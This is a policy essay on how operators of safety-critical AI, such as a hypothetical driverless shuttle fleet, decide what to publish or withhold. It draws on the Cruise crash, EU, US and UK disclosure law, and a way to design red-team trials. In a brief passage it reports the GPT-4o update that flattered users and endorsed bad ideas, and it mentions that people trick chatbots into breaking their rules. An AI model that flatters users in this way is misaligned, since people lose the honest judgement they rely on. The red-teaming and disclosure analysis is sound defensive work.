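A stranger could use Waymo's published guide to stop a car more easily than to drive one away, because Waymo authenticates anyone who wants to move it. The shuttle company similarly lets anyone press the stop button but not restart the shuttle. In the guide, Waymo tells responders who cannot reach it in an emergency to move the car by whatever means are appropriate, even though this will probably damage its sensors.

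The guide contains much less about where the driving system fails. Waymo describes the car as intended for all rain, fog and other weather, and lists only widespread snow or ice as a limiting condition. The guide gives no detection rates or thresholds, so neither would-be attackers nor cyclists learn much about the cameras' weaknesses.

Even if the guide were sent only to emergency services, it would not stay secret for long, because too many people would have it. Waymo reports having trained more than 35,000 first responders at over 150 agencies in person. The restriction could also keep the guide from others who may need it, such as a tow-truck driver or a crew from the next town.

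Even people on the distribution list may not have the document when they need it. A 2024 Culver City Police Department training bulletin, *Waymo autonomously driven Jaguar I-Pace*, directs officers to a guidebook in the watch commander's office. A copy on an officer's phone would be more useful at the roadside. Training also helps. EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, describes an online Waymo course that covers rescuing passengers and disconnecting the battery.

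The shuttle company should still keep some details out of its public plan, such as the questions its staff use to check that a caller is a firefighter. It should also write the version it files with the regulator assuming that outsiders may request it. In California, Michael Damm requested every deployment applicant's plan under the state's public records law (*CA DMV Self Driving Vehicle Law Enforcement Interaction Plans*).

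### Regulators and investigators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision because it clears the road, but here the car did not recognise that somebody was underneath it. Investigators therefore needed to know what the car did after the impact, what it had detected and which rule it was following.

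Cruise staff met officials the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had intended to show a video of the crash rather than explain what happened. Poor internet connections interfered with the video in some meetings, and nobody pointed out the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

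The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Three financial penalties followed in 2024:

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Justice Department | $500,000 | A false report to NHTSA |

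The penalties came to about $2.1 million, which was small for a company owned by General Motors. Losing the permits did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer run its driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, although the crash was not its only reason.

An attacker could not have used the fact that a taxi had dragged a woman, so withholding it protected nobody. It also delayed scrutiny of a rule that could have injured someone else. Operators should not decide which parts of an accident investigators hear about.

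A regulator does not have to collect every engineering file in advance. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that manufacturers should describe how their evidence supports the safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe, because the full evidence can be highly technical and voluminous. Collecting less also means fewer secrets can be stolen from the regulator's computers. But the company chooses what to describe. The department has a new power to demand information about incidents, but it can use that power only for incidents it has heard of.

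Crash data can be incomplete too. The California DMV requires a recorder that stores at least the last 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision. The dragging happened after the taxi hit the woman, so a recorder that met only this minimum could have missed it. The shuttle company should keep recording until a person has confirmed that the shuttle is safe to move, and should give investigators the whole recording.

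### Outside researchers

An operator can miss a serious fault if the overall test results make it look small. Suppose the supplier tests the driving model on 10,000 encounters with people, ten of whom use wheelchairs. If the model misses three wheelchair users and nobody else, it detects 99.97% of people but only 70% of wheelchair users. An outside researcher who specialises in disability might check the figure for wheelchair users first.

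Epic, a medical records company, sold hundreds of American hospitals a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic disputed the researchers' method, but the results gave hospitals reason to test the model on their own patients.

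The Michigan researchers had access to patients' records and the model's scores. They did not need Epic to publish its code, and publishing the records would have been wrong. The shuttle company could similarly let researchers test the model on recorded scenes at its office, or run a shuttle on a closed track with volunteers in wheelchairs behind a barrier. The company would know who had access and could keep the model file private.

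Researchers who can see only a model's inputs and outputs may not be able to explain a fault. Hall and colleagues report critics' warnings that fixes can also be harder to find when researchers cannot look inside the model. A researcher who finds that the model fails to detect wheelchairs may therefore need help from an engineer who can inspect the training data.

Researchers also need to know that the company will not sue them for reporting what they find. Hall and colleagues note that unclear and inconsistent policies still put AI researchers at risk. Software companies often offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The shuttle company could do the same for laboratory tests, but should not reward anyone for experimenting on shuttles in traffic. It can reasonably ask for time to respond before a researcher publishes, but if it can also veto publication, the research is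 no longer an outside check.

### People exposed to the system

A passenger can avoid riding in a driverless car by taking a taxi, but a cyclist still has to share the street with driverless cars. Hall and colleagues argue that when people cannot meaningfully opt out of a technology, it may need ways to earn public trust even if few people understand it or ask for openness. Most residents will never read a safety case, but they benefit if someone independent has read it and can say publicly whether the vehicles are safe.

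To judge the risk, the public needs injury rates as well as injury counts. If 40 shuttles each drive 100 km a day, they cover 1.46 million km in a year. Two injuries in that year would be a rate of about 1.4 per million km, which residents could compare with the rate for the buses the shuttles replaced. But with only two injuries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 per million km, so the company should not claim after one good year that the shuttles are safer.

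To protect themselves, people need advice they can act on. A wheelchair user can follow advice to wait until a shuttle has stopped, but not advice that depends on measuring the light level at a crossing. The warning has to reach her at the crossing or the bus stop, in a form she can use, because few people look up a safety report before going out. Neither the injury rate nor the warning gives an attacker the exact conditions in which the cameras fail.

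A warning can also shift the burden onto the person in danger. If the company tells wheelchair users to stay away from its route after sunset, it keeps its service running by limiting where those users can go. The company should first stop running the shuttles at dusk, then use warnings for any risk that remains.

Residents may also want a chance to object. Waymo files its passenger safety plan with the California Public Utilities Commission, and according to the filing, the commission's rules allow anyone to respond to or protest an update. Residents can do this only if the plan contains enough detail to disagree with.

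### Published behaviour of general-purpose models

Some developers of general-purpose AI models publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, ranks the instructions a model may receive, so that OpenAI's rules override those of a business using the model, which override the user's. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and a much longer one in January 2026. The longer version gives reasons for most of its guidance and sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping to create biological weapons.

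OpenAI wants the public to be able to understand and debate its choices. Anthropic argues that publishing how Claude is meant to behave lets people tell intended behaviour from mistakes, make informed choices about using it and give useful feedback. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI's Model Spec already ruled out flattery, so users could tell that this was a fault by the company's own standard.

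Both companies withhold some information. OpenAI says its public Model Spec may omit some details but is consistent with what the company intends. Anthropic's constitution mentions more specific guidance without reproducing it, and does not cover some specialised models. Neither document gives the settings of the separate filters that look for dangerous requests.

Knowing a rule could help someone get round it, as it helps ambulance callers who exaggerate. A person who knows that a model gives nurses fuller answers about medicines has a reason to claim to be a nurse. Publication weakens such a rule more than it weakens an absolute limit, which applies whatever the user claims.

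There is little public evidence that publishing these documents has made misuse easier. People were tricking chatbots into breaking their rules before either document existed, and chatbots are easy to probe. The lack of evidence is only weak reassurance, since someone who used the Model Spec to plan an attack would have no reason to mention it.

Shuttles are much harder to probe than chatbots, so the evidence from chatbots does not settle how much the company should publish. The company could still borrow the idea of publishing intended behaviour. If its public description said that a shuttle stays where it is after hitting someone, a witness who saw one pull away would know that something had gone wrong. The company would have to publish a separate warning that the cameras may miss a wheelchair user at dusk, because a description of intended behaviour would not cover failures.

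## What the law requires operators to publish and lets them withhold

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily publish how they want their models to behave, and either could stop at any time. Where the law requires disclosure, legislators have decided who receives the information, what a company may withhold and who can challenge it. Few of those legislators were thinking of driverless shuttles, so an operator has to work out its duties from product law, crash-reporting rules and public-records law.

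### Instructions and registers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider (usually the supplier), who develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer (usually the operator), who uses it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's high-risk duties and removed some machines from their scope, so what an operator can expect depends on the machine. It did not reword the Act's main articles on disclosure and confidentiality (13, 15, 49 and 78).

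| System | When the operator must get instructions | Where the provider registers it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance dispatch software | From 2 December 2027 | EU database, open to the public |
| AI safety component at a waterworks | From 2 December 2027 | National register |
| Infusion pump whose AI needs outside assessment | From 2 August 2028 | Nowhere under Article 49 |
| AI guard on a factory machine | Under matching machinery rules, due by 2 August 2028 | Nowhere under Article 49 |
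| Driverless shuttle | When vehicle law adopts matching rules | Nowhere under Article 49 |

The shuttles are mostly outside the Act because vehicles are in a group of products that only a few of its articles apply to. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group.

If a supplier has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, that unit and later units of the same design are exempt from the duties until the design changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, which would include many ambulance services, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

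The European Commission's *Article 13*, an online copy of the amended text, requires the provider to give the deployer concise, complete and correct instructions. These must state the system's limitations, its tested accuracy, robustness and security, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those results. They must also cover foreseeable risks to health and safety, including risks from misuse. If the shuttles came under this rule, the supplier would have to tell the company that the driving model misses wheelchair users at dusk.

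Article 13 contains no exception for trade secrets or security. A supplier that applied the IET's advice on strict confidentiality to its own customers would break the law. The supplier has some choice about how much detail to include, since the instructions must be relevant and comprehensible to the people using them. For example, an ambulance service needs to know that its dispatch software is less accurate for callers who are short of breath, but it does not need a list of the phrases that change a caller's score.

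Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. It also requires the provider to protect the system against people who tamper with training data, craft misleading inputs or try to extract confidential information, so keeping a known weakness secret is not enough.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements, a system that meets certain conditions also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The Omnibus made this existing rule explicit. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to publish the vulnerabilities they have fixed, though in justified cases they may delay publication for security reasons until users have had a chance to install the fix. The duty to publish does not cover unfixed vulnerabilities.

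The public learns about high-risk systems mainly through registration. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires providers to register in an EU database most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include prioritising emergency calls. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires each entry to describe the system's purpose and, briefly, its inputs and operating logic. The entry must also include the electronic instructions for use, so anyone can read the limitations that Article 13 requires the provider to state. These requirements are roughly the opposite of what the IET recommends.

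AI systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Even there, the provider leaves out the operating logic and the instructions. Safety components for road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity are registered in national databases, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Article 49 does not specify what a national entry must contain or whether the public may read it. Whether residents can look up the AI at their waterworks might therefore depend on the country.

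The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty to register is in Section 5 (Article 49), so it seems to have applied since August 2026. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it is hard to see what a provider would have to register before then.

The Omnibus also ended the requirement for a provider to publish a summary of why it thinks its Annex III system poses too little risk to count as high-risk. The provider must still register the system and name the legal condition it relies on, and national authorities can ask for the full assessment.

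Article 78 requires the authorities, and everyone else who applies the Act, to keep what they learn confidential. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, an explanatory passage in the Act, lists the interests that confidentiality protects, including trade secrets, public and national security, and legal proceedings. Under Article 78, authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they may still issue warnings. Article 78 has applied since August 2025, more than two years before any operator can demand Article 13 instructions.

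### American crash reports

American law requires companies to give the federal regulator detailed crash reports but lets them withhold some of the most useful parts from the public. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, issued in April 2025 and in effect since June 2025, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving and some driver-assistance systems. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026), companies may claim that three fields are confidential business information: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was within its operating limits, and the written account of the crash.

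NHTSA publishes the data every month with these claims blacked out. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* reports that the agency will review the claims later for possible release, so a weak claim can stand until the agency reviews it. The National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* (2024) also describes the public file as redacted. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for three more years. According to PolicyRisk, the agency expects its changes to cut companies' reporting time from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

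Each of the three fields could help a resident judge the vehicles. Consumer Reports argues that the written accounts help researchers and the public understand how a crash happened, and it objects to letting manufacturers redact them. The software version would help show whether an update had made a certain kind of crash less common.

The operating-limits field mainly shows whether the vehicle was within its limits when it crashed. If a shuttle crashes in fog too thick for its limits, the company has failed to keep it within them, but if it crashes on a clear day on a mapped street, the limits themselves may be wrong. This information would be of little use to an attacker or a competitor, so it is hard to see why a company should be able to withhold it.

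The legal basis for withholding these fields is commercial confidentiality. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that commercial information counts as confidential, and federal agencies may withhold it from people who request it, at least when the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A company that has always been secretive therefore has a stronger claim, and it does not have to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Someone who wants the records can sue, and the judge can read the disputed passages in private, but few people will go to court over a paragraph about a single crash.

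### Waymo's permit file

In October 2021, the California DMV told Waymo that somebody had requested records about its application to deploy driverless cars. Waymo provided redacted copies. The requester challenged some of the redactions, and Waymo withdrew a few. The DMV said it would release the remaining redacted text unless a court ordered it not to, so Waymo sued in January 2022.

Waymo wanted to withhold details of how its emergency backup system worked, how it assessed and dealt with the causes of collisions, and how its cars drove in certain conditions, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Sues the California DMV to Keep Driverless Crash Data Secret* (2022). Government Technology, a trade magazine, reported that the company also wanted to withhold crash descriptions.

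On 22 February 2022, in *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles*, a Sacramento County Superior Court judge granted a preliminary injunction keeping the disputed passages secret. The ruling rests on trade secrecy alone and does not mention any claim that an attacker could use the information. Waymo argued that competitors would learn how it designed and ran its cars. In California, the owner of a trade secret may refuse to disclose it unless secrecy would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. The judge had no evidence of either, thought Waymo very likely to win, and saw no harm to anyone in keeping the passages secret for the time being.

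The DMV told the court that it did not oppose the injunction, and the requester never joined the case, which Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) described as an apparent key factor in the ruling. The judge therefore had Waymo's declarations but no opposing argument, such as a statement from a cyclists' group explaining why its members needed to know how the cars behave in an emergency. Because the injunction was preliminary, it did not settle whether each passage was a trade secret.

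Trade secrecy and security are separate reasons for withholding information. For example, the supplier's method of training the driving model would be valuable to a competitor but of little use to an attacker. Knowing the exact light in which the cameras miss pedestrians would help an attacker much more than a competitor whose cars use a different model.

Trade secret claims and security claims also need different evidence. For a trade secret, a reviewer has to check whether competitors already know the information and whether it has commercial value. For a security claim, the reviewer has to check whether an attacker could use the information and whether anyone needs it to stay safe. An operator with a good security reason should therefore state it as one. If the operator marks everything "confidential business information" because the form offers that option, reviewers may never compare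 the danger of releasing a fact with the danger of withholding it.

### Redaction rules for frontier developers

California and New York have written redaction rules specifically for AI, but these apply to developers of the largest general-purpose models, not to operators of safety-critical machines. The shuttle company would probably only read the documents those developers publish, for example if its software agent used one of their models.

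California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the report's required contents, which include the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

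SB 53 keeps incident reports much more secret. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate agency within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury (Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025). The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public-records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The office and the state's attorney general may share them with legislators, the governor and other government bodies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary that does not identify the developers.

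SB 53 does not require any official to compare a redacted document with the original. An earlier California bill, SB 1047 (the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*), would have given the attorney general access to each developer's unredacted safety protocol, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 gives no such access, so the attorney general would probably have to start an investigation to see the full text.

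New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 let developers publish their safety protocols with "appropriate redactions", but gave state officials the right to request a nearly unredacted copy. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Because the amended Act borrows much of SB 53's wording, developers can expect similar grounds for redaction, but they should check New York's text for differences.

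### Freedom of information in the UK

Under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a public authority for information it holds. The authority normally has 20 working days to release the information or explain its refusal. The council that hires a private shuttle company and the regulator that licenses it are public authorities, but the company itself is not. Five of the Act's exemptions are most likely to matter.

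| Section | The authority may withhold information if | Public-interest test |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Safeguarding national security requires it | Yes |
| 31 | Release would be likely to hinder the prevention of crime | Yes |
| 38 | Release would be likely to endanger someone's health or safety | Yes |
| 41 | Someone gave it in confidence and could sue over its release | No, though courts consider the public interest when deciding whether a breach of confidence is unlawful |
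| 43 | It is a trade secret, or release would be likely to harm commercial interests | Yes |

Suppose a resident asks the council for everything the company has told it about the shuttles' cameras. To withhold any of it under section 38, the council must show that releasing it would be likely to endanger somebody. Tribunals have taken "likely" to mean a real and significant risk, which is a stricter test than the IET's "could lead to". Under the tribunals' test, the council could not withhold the fact that the shuttles stop in thick fog, but it might be able to withhold the exact lighting and clothing that make the cameras miss a pedestrian.

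Even then, the council may withhold the details only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release. If the two are equal, it must release them. Under this test, the council can consider that secrecy can also endanger people. It could tell the resident that the cameras sometimes miss people at dusk but withhold the light levels.

A resident who disagrees can ask the council to review its decision and then complain to the Information Commissioner, free of charge. The Commissioner can demand the withheld text and order its release. Either side can appeal to a tribunal, which can examine the text without showing it to the resident. National security claims are harder to challenge, because a minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive unless the tribunal overturns it.

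The Act applies only to information that an authority holds or that someone else holds on its behalf. If the company never sends the council its dusk test results, the resident may have nothing to request. A council can prevent this by requiring the company, in the contract, to supply the reports the council wants.

### Checking whether a redaction was justified

Outsiders cannot read redacted text, so to judge a redaction they have to rely on the company's explanation or on someone independent who can read the original.

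| Rule | What the public learns about missing information | Who can read the original | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Usually nothing | National authorities | Complain to the authority |
| US crash reports | Which field is missing, and that the company calls it confidential | NHTSA | Request the record, then sue |
| California permit files | Which passages are missing | The DMV if it holds them, and a judge in a court case | Request the file, then go to court |
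| SB 53 published documents | What kind of information is missing, and why | The developer, and the state if it investigates | Ask the attorney general to act |
| UK freedom of information | Which exemption the authority used, and usually why | The authority, the Commissioner and the tribunal | Complain free of charge |

The British system gives an outsider the best chance of a proper check, because an independent official can read the original and complaining is free. SB 53 requires a better explanation than the American crash-reporting rules do, but usually leaves the developer to judge its own redactions. A crash-reporting rule could combine the two by requiring the company to mark each redaction as a trade secret or a security risk and explain why in a sentence, and by having an independent official read the original if anyone complained.

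People may not complain about information they do not know exists, so the official should also check some redactions at random. Suppose a company redacts 100 crash reports in a year, ten of them without good reason. If the official checks 20 of the 100, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is about 90%.

These checks would not have exposed what Cruise did in 2023, because the company left the dragging out of its written reports instead of blacking it out. To find an omission like that, a regulator has to compare the report with evidence the company did not write, such as the car's recording or the ambulance crew's notes.

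## Deciding what to release and to whom

An official who checks redactions sees them only after the company has chosen what to black out, and most decisions about releasing information never reach an official. For example, a press officer may want to name a new sensor, the annual report may need a sentence about fog, or another town's operator may ask whether anyone else has had trouble with camera mounts. Without a routine for such decisions, the outcome depends on which manager handles the request.

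### The NCSC's release review

The NCSC advises developers to review material before they release it, and suggests four checks:

1. Compare the material with attacks that people have already carried out using public information. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes several, including the one on Proofpoint's email filter.
2. Compare it with the weaknesses of the system itself.
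3. Work out how the release would benefit the organisation, the system or the wider community.
4. Decide whether the message is worth the security risk.

A safety engineer who knows the weaknesses has to do the second check and read anything technical before it goes out, because the company's rules keep the press officer from seeing the list of unfixed faults. The NCSC also wants opinions from people with different backgrounds, and asks developers to consider where else a model might be used. A fact that is harmless about a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h may matter more if the supplier later sells the same model for coaches travelling at 80 km/h.

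The review has one serious gap for an operator whose machines can injure people. It covers the risks and possible benefits of disclosing information, but not who might get hurt if the company withholds it. The NCSC was writing for developers of all kinds of machine learning, most of whom would injure nobody by withholding information.

### Five questions and five choices

The shuttle company can fill the gap by asking five questions about each item:

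1. Can people observe it anyway? If a week at the bus stop would reveal it, secrecy buys a week.
2. What could someone do with it that they could not do already? The reviewer should name an action and an injury, because "it might help an attacker" is true of almost anything.
3. How many machines share the weakness?
4. How soon can the company fix it?
5. Who is safer for knowing, and how much detail do they need?

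The last question sets a minimum. Anyone who needs a fact to avoid injury should get it in a form they can use, and the answers to the other four questions only affect how much more the company releases. The number of affected machines can be a reason both to withhold information and to share it. A weakness in every vehicle that runs the supplier's model is more useful to an attacker than a loose camera on shuttle 9, but more operators also need to hear about it.

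| Choice | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Publish | People can see it anyway, or need all of it to stay safe |
| Publish a summary | The public needs the warning, and only an attacker needs the detail |
| Release to a restricted group | The people who need the detail are few and known |
| Delay until a fix | The detail would help an attacker now, and the fix has a date |
| Withhold, with a review date | It would help an attacker, and nobody outside is safer for knowing |

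One fact can get several of these treatments, because most facts about a fault include both a warning and a trigger. For example, "The shuttle may not detect you at dusk" is a warning, while the exact light and clothing that cause the failure are the trigger. Reviewers can settle much of the argument about openness by separating the two.

Every restriction needs a date by which someone must justify it again. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* takes "regularly" to mean anything from continuously or weekly for high risks to quarterly or yearly for lower ones. The company could use the same scale, reviewing the restriction on an unfixed fault every week and the restriction on a harmless-looking threshold every quarter. If nobody renews a restriction on time, the item should go to the head of safety, because publishing it automatically could be dangerous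 and keeping it secret by default would make the date pointless.

### Four decisions about the shuttles

Suppose the company reviews four items together. The first two are the stopping rule and the fog limit. The third is the largest difference the software allows between the camera's and the lidar's estimates of the distance to an object before it stops the shuttle. The fourth is the fault that makes the driving model miss some wheelchair users at dusk.

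| | Stops for obstacles | Fog limit | Sensor-disagreement threshold | Unfixed fault at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders observe it? | At once | On a foggy day | Only through long experiments | By luck, or after months |
| What could an attacker do? | Halt or trap a shuttle | Very little | Interfere with a sensor without setting off the check | Cause a collision |
| How many machines? | All 40 | All 40 | All 40 | All 40, and other fleets with the same model |
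| How soon can the company fix it? | It should not | Nothing to fix | About a month, to test a new value | Perhaps a year |
| Who is safer for knowing? | Everyone in the street | Passengers, cyclists, assistants | Safety engineers, the regulator | Wheelchair users, other operators, the regulator |
| Decision | Publish | Publish the limit, restrict the test data | Withhold the number, review each quarter | Warn now, share details privately, publish them after the fix |

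Although the stopping rule is the only one of the four that people are known to have exploited on other companies' vehicles, it is the easiest to decide on, because withholding it could not have kept it hidden.

Publishing the fog limit tells an attacker the worst conditions in which the shuttles still run, which is when he would want to attack. The margin in the limit removes most of this risk, because the service stops well before fog starts to impair the cameras. An operator that sets its limit at the edge of what its sensors can manage has a better reason to keep it secret, but it should set a more cautious limit instead.

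The company can tell the public that a shuttle stops when its sensors disagree but keep the threshold confidential. Technicians still need to know that the check exists and whether it is working.

The dusk fault is the hardest case because the trigger could kill a member of the public. The company should stop running at dusk, which would also remove most of the trigger's value to an attacker. But the same light might occur at noon under a railway bridge, so the exact conditions are worth withholding until the engineers have checked.

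### How many months secrecy buys

Withholding the trigger only helps while nobody hostile has found it. Suppose outsiders find it at a constant rate *r* per month. The chance that it is still secret after *t* months is then e^(−rt), and adding up those chances over *T* months gives the expected time protected:

(1 − e^(−rT))/r

If the fix takes 12 months, the company can expect about one month of protection when *r* is 1 and about 10.7 months when *r* is 0.02.

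Whether those months justify withholding the item depends on how much harm secrecy does. Suppose an attacker who knows the trigger would do *A* units of harm a month, and secrecy does *W* units of harm a month to people who would have protected themselves had they known. Over *T* months, publishing now leads to *A* units of harm every month, while withholding leads to *W* every month plus *A* in each month after an attacker discovers the trigger. Withholding is better only if the ratio of *A* to *W* is greater than *T* divided by the number of months before discovery. All the rates in this table are invented.

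| Rate *r* per month | Months protected out of 12 | *A* must be more than this many times *W* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.02 | 10.7 | 1.1 |

If an attack would do five times as much harm as silence, the company should withhold at the three lower rates and publish at the highest. A faster repair can reverse the decision to publish. At *r* = 1, with a fix in three months instead of twelve, *A* needs to be only 3.2 times *W* to justify withholding, so the company should withhold there too. Selling more vehicles strengthens the case for publishing. If the supplier puts the same model in ten towns and ten times as many people are watching, a rate of 0.02 becomes 0.2, and the protected time falls from 10.7 months to about 4.5.

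The calculation also favors a summary in most cases, because a public warning brings *W* close to zero while keeping the trigger secret. Withholding the trigger is then worthwhile at almost any value of *r*. The formula treats the first discovery as though it informed every attacker, but many finders will be honest or tell no one, so *r* should count only the discoveries that end up with someone hostile.

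### What anyone knows about the rate

The nearest measurements come from ordinary software. In 2017, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, studied vulnerabilities that one group had targeted and that the software's makers did not know about. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that somebody else would find a given vulnerability within a year was 5.7%. This gives an *r* of about 0.005, which means a secret would stay protected for 11.7 months out of 12. Lawfare cautions that the dataset was small and possibly unusual.

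*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap, with 12.7% across its whole dataset and a range from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. For those two products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came in the first month after the original disclosure, so a constant rate would overstate how long those secrets lasted at the start. These percentages are hard to compare with RAND's because the length of time examined can change the result significantly, as *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) pointed out.

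Even an accurate average is a poor guide to how long any one secret will last. The attack programs in RAND's study survived for 6.9 years on average, but The Intercept (2017) reported that a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or more. Chance alone would produce much the same spread if the programs failed at a constant rate. RAND also found no pattern that would have identified the long-lived ones in advance. For instance, severe flaws did not disappear sooner than minor ones.

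These figures are also old, and AI tools have since made it much easier to find flaws in code. Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, said in March 2026 that its security mailing list had gone from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*). Many of these reports are duplicates. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires anyone who finds a bug with AI's help to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find the same one, often on the same day. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) estimates that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

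None of this gives a rate for driving models. Anyone can run an AI tool on the Linux code, but outsiders do not have the shuttles' model or logs. How the company found a fault therefore helps it estimate *r*. If an engineer found the dusk fault by running a commercial tool on the supplier's public base model, the company should assume that others can do the same this week. If she found it by going through a year of the fleet's private recordings, *r* is probably much lower.

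iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports developer Greg Dahlman's argument that AI has reduced the effort of finding bugs far more than the effort of fixing them, so shorter periods of secrecy will not solve the problem. This imbalance would be worse for a driving model that takes a year to retrain and test. As *r* rises and *T* stays the same, the company benefits less from secrecy and has to rely more on the operating limits.

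### Testing the claim with red teams

An operator could test the IET's claim that disclosure helps people cause failures by using red teams, which are groups that play the adversary so that the owner can learn from their attacks. In the simplest version, the company gives one team the document it may publish and withholds it from another. Both teams try to make a shuttle fail on a closed track or in a simulator, with dummies for pedestrians, and the company counts how often each succeeds.

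The team without the document must have everything a real outsider would have, including the earlier annual reports and time to watch the shuttles from the kerb. Otherwise the test would measure the value of having any information at all. The company should also write down what counts as success before anyone starts, and have the results judged by someone who does not know which team had the document.

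A small trial that finds no difference is poor evidence that a document is safe to publish. If the success rate rises from 10% without the document to 30% with it, the company needs about 62 independent attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. With ten attempts in each group, the result might be one success against three, which could easily be luck. Rarer successes require far more attempts, about 770 per group to detect a rise from 1% to 3%.

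The attempts also have to be independent, and 62 attempts by one team are not, because the members share ideas and learn from each failure. Once a team finds a method that works, its next ten attempts will probably work too, while a team that starts with a bad theory may fail repeatedly. If, for illustration, attempts by the same team had a correlation of 0.3, ten of them would provide about as much information as 2.7 independent attempts. The company would then need about 23 teams in each group, with each team making ten attempts.

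With only two teams the problem is worse, because no number of attempts can separate the effect of the document from the effect of one team being better. The company can partly fix this by using two documents about two different weaknesses. Half the teams get the first document, half get the second, and every team attacks both weaknesses. The company can then compare each team's results on the weakness its document covers with its results on the other weakness.

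Few bus companies could pay for this, but the supplier might, since it sells to several towns. It should add a group that receives only the public summary, which is what most operators would publish. Because a red team can only show the harm from disclosure, the supplier could also test for benefits by giving the summary to some wheelchair users and cyclists and seeing whether they make safer choices in a simulated street.

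### Harmless items that reveal more together

Reviewers who check one document at a time can approve several that together reveal a secret. Suppose the shuttles' route has 50 crossings, and an attacker wants to know where the cameras are weakest. A job advertisement lists experience with low sun as a requirement, which suggests the cameras are weakest at the 20 crossings where shuttles face west. A council tender for hedge-cutting "to assist automated vehicles" names ten crossings, four of which are among those 20. Neither document mentions a weakness, and each would pass the NCSC's checks on its own, but together they narrow the attacker's search from 50 crossings to four.

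Changes between versions can reveal as much as the text. If the published fog limit moves from 60 metres to 80 in March, a careful reader will guess that something went wrong in February. The company should usually still publish the new limit, because people need the right one, but it should expect to be asked why it changed.

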